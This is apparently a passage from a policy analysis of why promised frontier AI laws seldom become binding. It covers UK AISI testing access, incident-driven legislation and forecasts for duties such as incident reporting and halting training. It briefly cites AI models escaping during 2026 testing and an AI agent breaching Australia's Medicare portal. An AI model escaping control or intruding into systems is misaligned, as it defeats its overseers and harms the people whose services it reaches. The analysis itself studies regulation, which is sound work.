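| OpenAI lets AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 | Surprising, because both companies faced the same threat | Fits only if Anthropic was under more pressure |
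| AISI is due to lose new models from both companies in late September | Possible, but the threat had not changed much that month | Fits closely, since the White House had asked for this |
| Narayan announces in October that early access will continue | Surprising, because a British law was hardly more likely | Fits closely, since the White House had withdrawn its request |

American pressure is the better explanation overall, although the evidence for it is weaker for 1 September than for the following weeks. Reports of a White House request came more than three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have had its own reasons to be careful, since the Commerce Department had restricted its models in June. It may also have treated a release to approved partners differently from a public one.

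In the model, American pressure raises V, the cost to a company of cooperating. If annoying the White House would cost the company 50, V rises from 10 to 60. The British threat is worth only 40 at its strongest, so the company refuses, and a more believable bill would not have changed its mind.

The White House withdrew its request in October, which would have cut V back to 10. If the British threat was by then worth only 5, the companies should still have refused access, but they restored it. This suggests that working with AISI is ordinarily a very small burden, or even a net benefit once a company counts the free testing and good publicity.

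L may also be negative for some companies. By that autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for regulation, so threatening them with regulation in general would not have worked, though they might still have disliked the particular law Britain would have passed.

The threat of legislation may still have had some effect, particularly in 2024, when a law looked more likely. Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, a week after Labour published its manifesto. The tests were already finished by then, so the manifesto can hardly have prompted them, but Peter Kyle had been calling for compulsory testing since February, and the polls suggested that he would soon be in government. Anthropic might just as well have wanted the tests without any threat of a law.

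Cooperation is less dependable when a company has more to lose from it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic removed some information from the report before publication, and Byrne asked to see the full version.

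White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* on 4 December to share the missing information, because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December and arguing that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety.

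Confidential disclosure would lower V, since competitors would not see the information. But Anthropic would have to trust a committee of MPs to keep its secrets, and might lose little by refusing. A law could name who may see such material, punish anyone who leaks it, and fine a company that withholds it.

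## What does the pattern predict for binding controls on advanced AI?

Over the next two or three years, governments will probably add duties to report and disclose, but will rarely give themselves the power to stop a model's release. Australia is the most likely country to pass a new national law. Britain will probably still have no frontier AI act at the end of 2027. These forecasts rest on little evidence, and the five explanations for the missing laws have different implications for what would change the forecasts.

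### What each explanation expects

| If the main cause is | Expect in 2027 and 2028 | A result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | New laws where large developers are divided or in favour | Britain refuses a testing bill that all the leading developers support |
| Fear of losing investment or models | Britain adopts a duty soon after the United States does | Britain moves first, or still refuses after Congress acts |
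| Waiting for other countries | A British bill soon after a G20 agreement | An agreement, but no bill by the next election |
| Drafting trouble or lack of time | A consultation, then a narrow bill | Another year without a consultation |
| Reliance on safety institutes | A bill after a developer next refuses AISI a model | Another refusal and still no bill |

If Jonathan Reynolds's argument about access is right, an American testing law should make Britain more willing to legislate, because developers would have little reason to leave over tests they already had to pass at home. But a minister who was only waiting for others to act would also become more willing. A G20 agreement without an American law would separate the two explanations better, because a minister worried about access would still refuse.

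The forecast about safety institutes has already failed once, when AISI lost access to models in September 2026 and no bill followed. The lobbying forecast has done better. IAPP reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed two more AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI had endorsed independent audits that September. But California was passing frontier AI laws before OpenAI changed its position, so the company's support may not have been decisive.

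### How many promised laws became binding

The table below shows the time from a government's first public promise, or from the first bill where legislators led, until an authority can enforce the duties against frontier developers.

| Law | Clock starts | Enforceable | Within two years? | Within four years? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | July 2019 | August 2026 | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | July 2021 | January 2026, with fines suspended | No | No |
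| Canada's AIDA | June 2022 | Never | No | No |
| China's general AI law | June 2023 | Not yet | No | Open until June 2027 |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| UK frontier AI law | June 2024 | Not yet | No | Open until June 2028 |
| Australia's guardrails | September 2024 | Dropped | No | Open until September 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Due January 2027 | Due | Due |

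Seven of the eight laws were promised at least two years ago, and only California's became binding within two years. New York's should bring the count to two out of eight. Three were promised at least four years ago, and none of them became binding within four years. It would be unfair to include California's in the four-year count yet, because the British and Australian laws promised in the same year have until 2028 to become binding.

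A delayed law can still take effect. Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission, but the Commission published its proposal more than a year after that deadline. Of the six laws that missed the two-year mark, the EU's and South Korea's have since taken effect.

One promised law in seven became binding within two years, or 14 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to 58 per cent. Even if each promised law had an even chance of becoming binding in that time, seven promises would produce at most one success about 6 per cent of the time ((1 + 7)/2⁷). The four-year figure is even weaker, because three failures in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³) if the true rate were 60 per cent.

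The success rate depends on the start dates chosen and on which measures are counted. South Korea's parliament let its earlier AI bills lapse in May 2024 and later merged new ones. Counting from the new bills would put South Korea within two years and double the number of successes. Adding Brazil and Chile, whose bills are more than two years old, would lower the rate to one in nine. Counting regulations as well as statutes would raise the rate, because China's rules for generative AI services took effect in 2023, four months after the public draft.

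The cases aren't independent either, since New York copied much of California's law. They are also the cases that attracted attention, and a promise made in one speech and then forgotten would be easy to miss. Before considering the particular country, a reasonable starting guess is that a new promise has between a one in ten and a one in three chance of being kept within two years.

### When an incident changes the odds

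The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore have little time to settle on their own account of what happened, which gives groups that want a new policy a chance to push for it.

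An event needs more than attention to change policy. Birkland's cases suggest that it has the most effect when people are ready with a proposal and their opponents are weak or divided. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, and a law followed seventeen months later. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 got enormous attention too, but nuclear power already had well-organised supporters and opponents, who fought over what the accident meant.

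#### Australia after the Medicare portal incident

Australia fits the theory fairly well. The incident did little damage but made a simple story. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when OpenAI finally e-mailed the government, it used a generic inbox that staff check once a day. Officials also already had proposals, including the abandoned guardrails and the standards that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced in July.

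Albanese justified the new duties partly by saying that "social licence is absolutely critical", at a time when many Australians were turning against AI companies' data centres. So the incident strengthened an existing campaign for rules, but so far it has led only to another promise.

#### Britain after the attack on its benefits system

The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in late November 2026 did more visible damage. The department took its online benefits and pensions services down as a precaution, though payments continued (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

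The government still did not commit to a frontier AI law. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) points out that ministers had refused to commit to an AI bill or regulator only weeks earlier, and that Andy Burnham answered the attack with four principles. Khan objected that "principles are not laws." Reynolds rejected a testing duty less than a week later.

The theory can account for this, because Britain did act, but on cyber security. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and to add an amendment committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services. Unlike any frontier AI bill, that bill was already nearly through Parliament.

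It was also unclear whom to blame. Burnham told MPs that the attack was AI-enabled but, as Martin notes, did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. Nobody in government publicly named a model or its developer, whereas in Australia the public knew which company's agent had got into the portal. The National Cyber Security Centre had also said that the growing number of AI-assisted attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, which supports improving defences more than testing models.

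A theory is easy to fit to two cases afterwards. A riskier prediction is that laws will resemble the events that prompted them. If so, Australia will probably keep its duty to report incidents even if it weakens the independent evaluations, and Britain will probably tighten its cyber rules long before it regulates developers. The British case is also very recent, and seventeen months will not have passed since the DWP attack until April 2028.

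### The American drug law of 1962

The best-known example of a disaster reviving a stalled bill comes from American drug regulation. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, mainly to lower prices by weakening patents, but also to make companies prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had cut so much from the bill that he disowned it.

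Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had been refusing to clear a sedative called thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Doctors elsewhere then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Relatively few were American, although the company had sent samples to over a thousand doctors in the United States. The Washington Post published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a much stronger version of the bill 87 days later, on 10 October.

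The act required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. It left out Kefauver's patent proposals. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kefauver's staff already had the clause ready when the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass it. For AI, this suggests that documents written before a disaster could matter a great deal, including British MPs' list of ten gaps and the bills that campaigners have drafted.

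The comparison fails in several respects. The FDA already reviewed drugs before sale, so Congress only had to turn the agency's power to object into a power to approve. Britain has no AI regulator to strengthen. Scientists could trace thalidomide's harm to one product and knew how to run a controlled trial, but nobody yet has an equally clear test of whether a very capable AI model is safe. No drug company could afford to abandon the American market, whereas an AI developer might do without Britain for a while.

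Thalidomide is also famous because a law followed. A list of technological disasters that produced no law would be longer and harder to compile.

### Which duties are likeliest to become law

The percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that Britain, Australia or the US Congress will make each duty binding on frontier developers by the end of 2028, and they depend mostly on what Australia does.

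| Duty | In the EU, Californian, New York and South Korean laws | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report serious incidents | All four, in different forms | 65% |
| Publish a safety plan | California and New York; the other two require risk assessments | 55% |
| Accept independent assessment | Only in part, as in California's SB 813 | 45% |
| Give the state access to a model on demand | EU | 30% |
| Withdraw a released model when ordered | EU; South Korea can order a company to stop a violation | 25% |
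| Pass an outside test before release | None | 15% |
| Halt training when ordered | None | 5% |

The pattern predicts that governments will require incident reporting first, because it costs developers little and needs few experts to administer. It also addresses ministers' most common complaint after an incident, which is that nobody told them. Requiring safety plans is almost as easy, since most leading developers already publish one.

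Independent assessment is less certain because California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 to satisfy the industry. SB 813 brings part of the idea back, but as IAPP describes it, the law places the duty on the state agency to name the assessors, which is much easier than deciding what happens when a model fails.

The pattern suggests that a power to withdraw a model is more likely to become law than a required test before release, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The EU has already enacted a withdrawal power, and a government can pass one hoping never to use it. A test before release applies to every new model, so officials need enough staff to avoid holding up the industry. They also share the blame if a model they passed later does harm. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have banned unsafe releases, and both governors insisted on something lighter.

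China is the main exception to this order, since it already examines public AI services before launch, though largely for their content. Pre-release testing also has influential supporters elsewhere. Constantin reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called in December for it to become the norm. OpenAI has asked Congress for the same. A serious accident involving a newly released model would probably raise the 15 per cent figure more than any of the others.

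The power to halt training comes last because it would require a government to know what is happening inside a company before there is a product, and to act on a forecast of danger. The escapes during testing in 2026 strengthen the case for this power, but no government has promised it.

### What markets and polls add

Prediction markets gave a federal AI law poor odds in 2026, but they are a weak guide to the next Congress. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* was at 28 per cent in mid-May, with $98,173 traded. The question covered, among other things, laws that ban particular AI systems or restrict how companies train them. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports a price of 13 per cent on 30 May, with about $99,000 traded. Roughly $1,000 of bets had therefore halved the odds.

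In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, put the chance that Congress would restrict deepfakes of real people by 3 January 2027 at 43 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for greater liability for AI harms and 13 per cent for restrictions on models above a certain size (*What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*). This supports the view that rules on frontier development are harder to pass than rules on visible misuse. In March 2026, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 24 per cent chance that Congress would override at least some state AI laws.

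Optimism about AI legislation can fade quickly. On Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, 25 forecasters in January 2025 put the chance of such a law before 2026 at 65 per cent. A similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asked about substantive regulation of AI systems, ended at 1 per cent, and Congress passed no such law. In June 2026, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

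Polls are far more favourable. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Britain, a survey published that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. Stopping powers are still near the bottom of the ranking above, so a lack of public support isn't what holds them back. People may support a rule in a poll but vote on other issues, such as the cost of living.

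### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January. They are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and liability, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. Control of Congress will let supporters hold hearings and schedule bills, but a frontier AI law would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

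Republicans and Democrats have some common ground. A commentary in Fortune (2026) by a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety laws, singles out the FRONTIER Act, the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the fight over overriding state laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

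The most likely deal would combine modest national duties with limits on state laws. America could then have fewer binding controls than before, if the national law were weaker than California's and New York's. The chance that Congress imposes enforceable safety duties on frontier developers before January 2029 is perhaps one in five. Trump's opposition is the main reason it isn't higher.

### Britain's G20 year and the signs of a serious promise

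Burnham hopes to agree the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. Enikos describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The summit will probably produce a statement of principles that each government can interpret for itself. In the UK, the chance of a frontier AI bill reaching Parliament is probably about one in ten by the end of 2027, rising to one in three by the next election. The one-in-ten estimate allows for ministers deciding they can't wait for the summit.

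A few signs would justify raising these figures, and they are harder to fake than a speech:

- a published text, which shows what ministers have decided;
- a responsible department, with a named minister who will look bad if the bill fails;
- a legislative slot, such as a place on the list of bills in the King's Speech;
- a budget for enforcement, since money for research or testing can be spent without any law;
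- a start date, preferably in the text itself.

A published text is probably the most useful early sign that a government is serious about legislating. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five governments that mean to legislate publish a text within two years, and only one in five of the others do. After two years without a text, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that the government is serious at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20 per cent. Britain reached two years without a text in the summer of 2026.

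A drafted bill may still fail to become law. Canada's AIDA was introduced in Parliament with a responsible department and a little money for a future commissioner, but it had no fixed start date and never passed. New York's law has an office, funding and a start date.

Australia has promised a regulator for its six duties, but the duties don't yet have a text or a date of their own. Britain has less in place to carry out its promise. The Budget included money for testing and defences, but no minister is responsible for introducing a bill.
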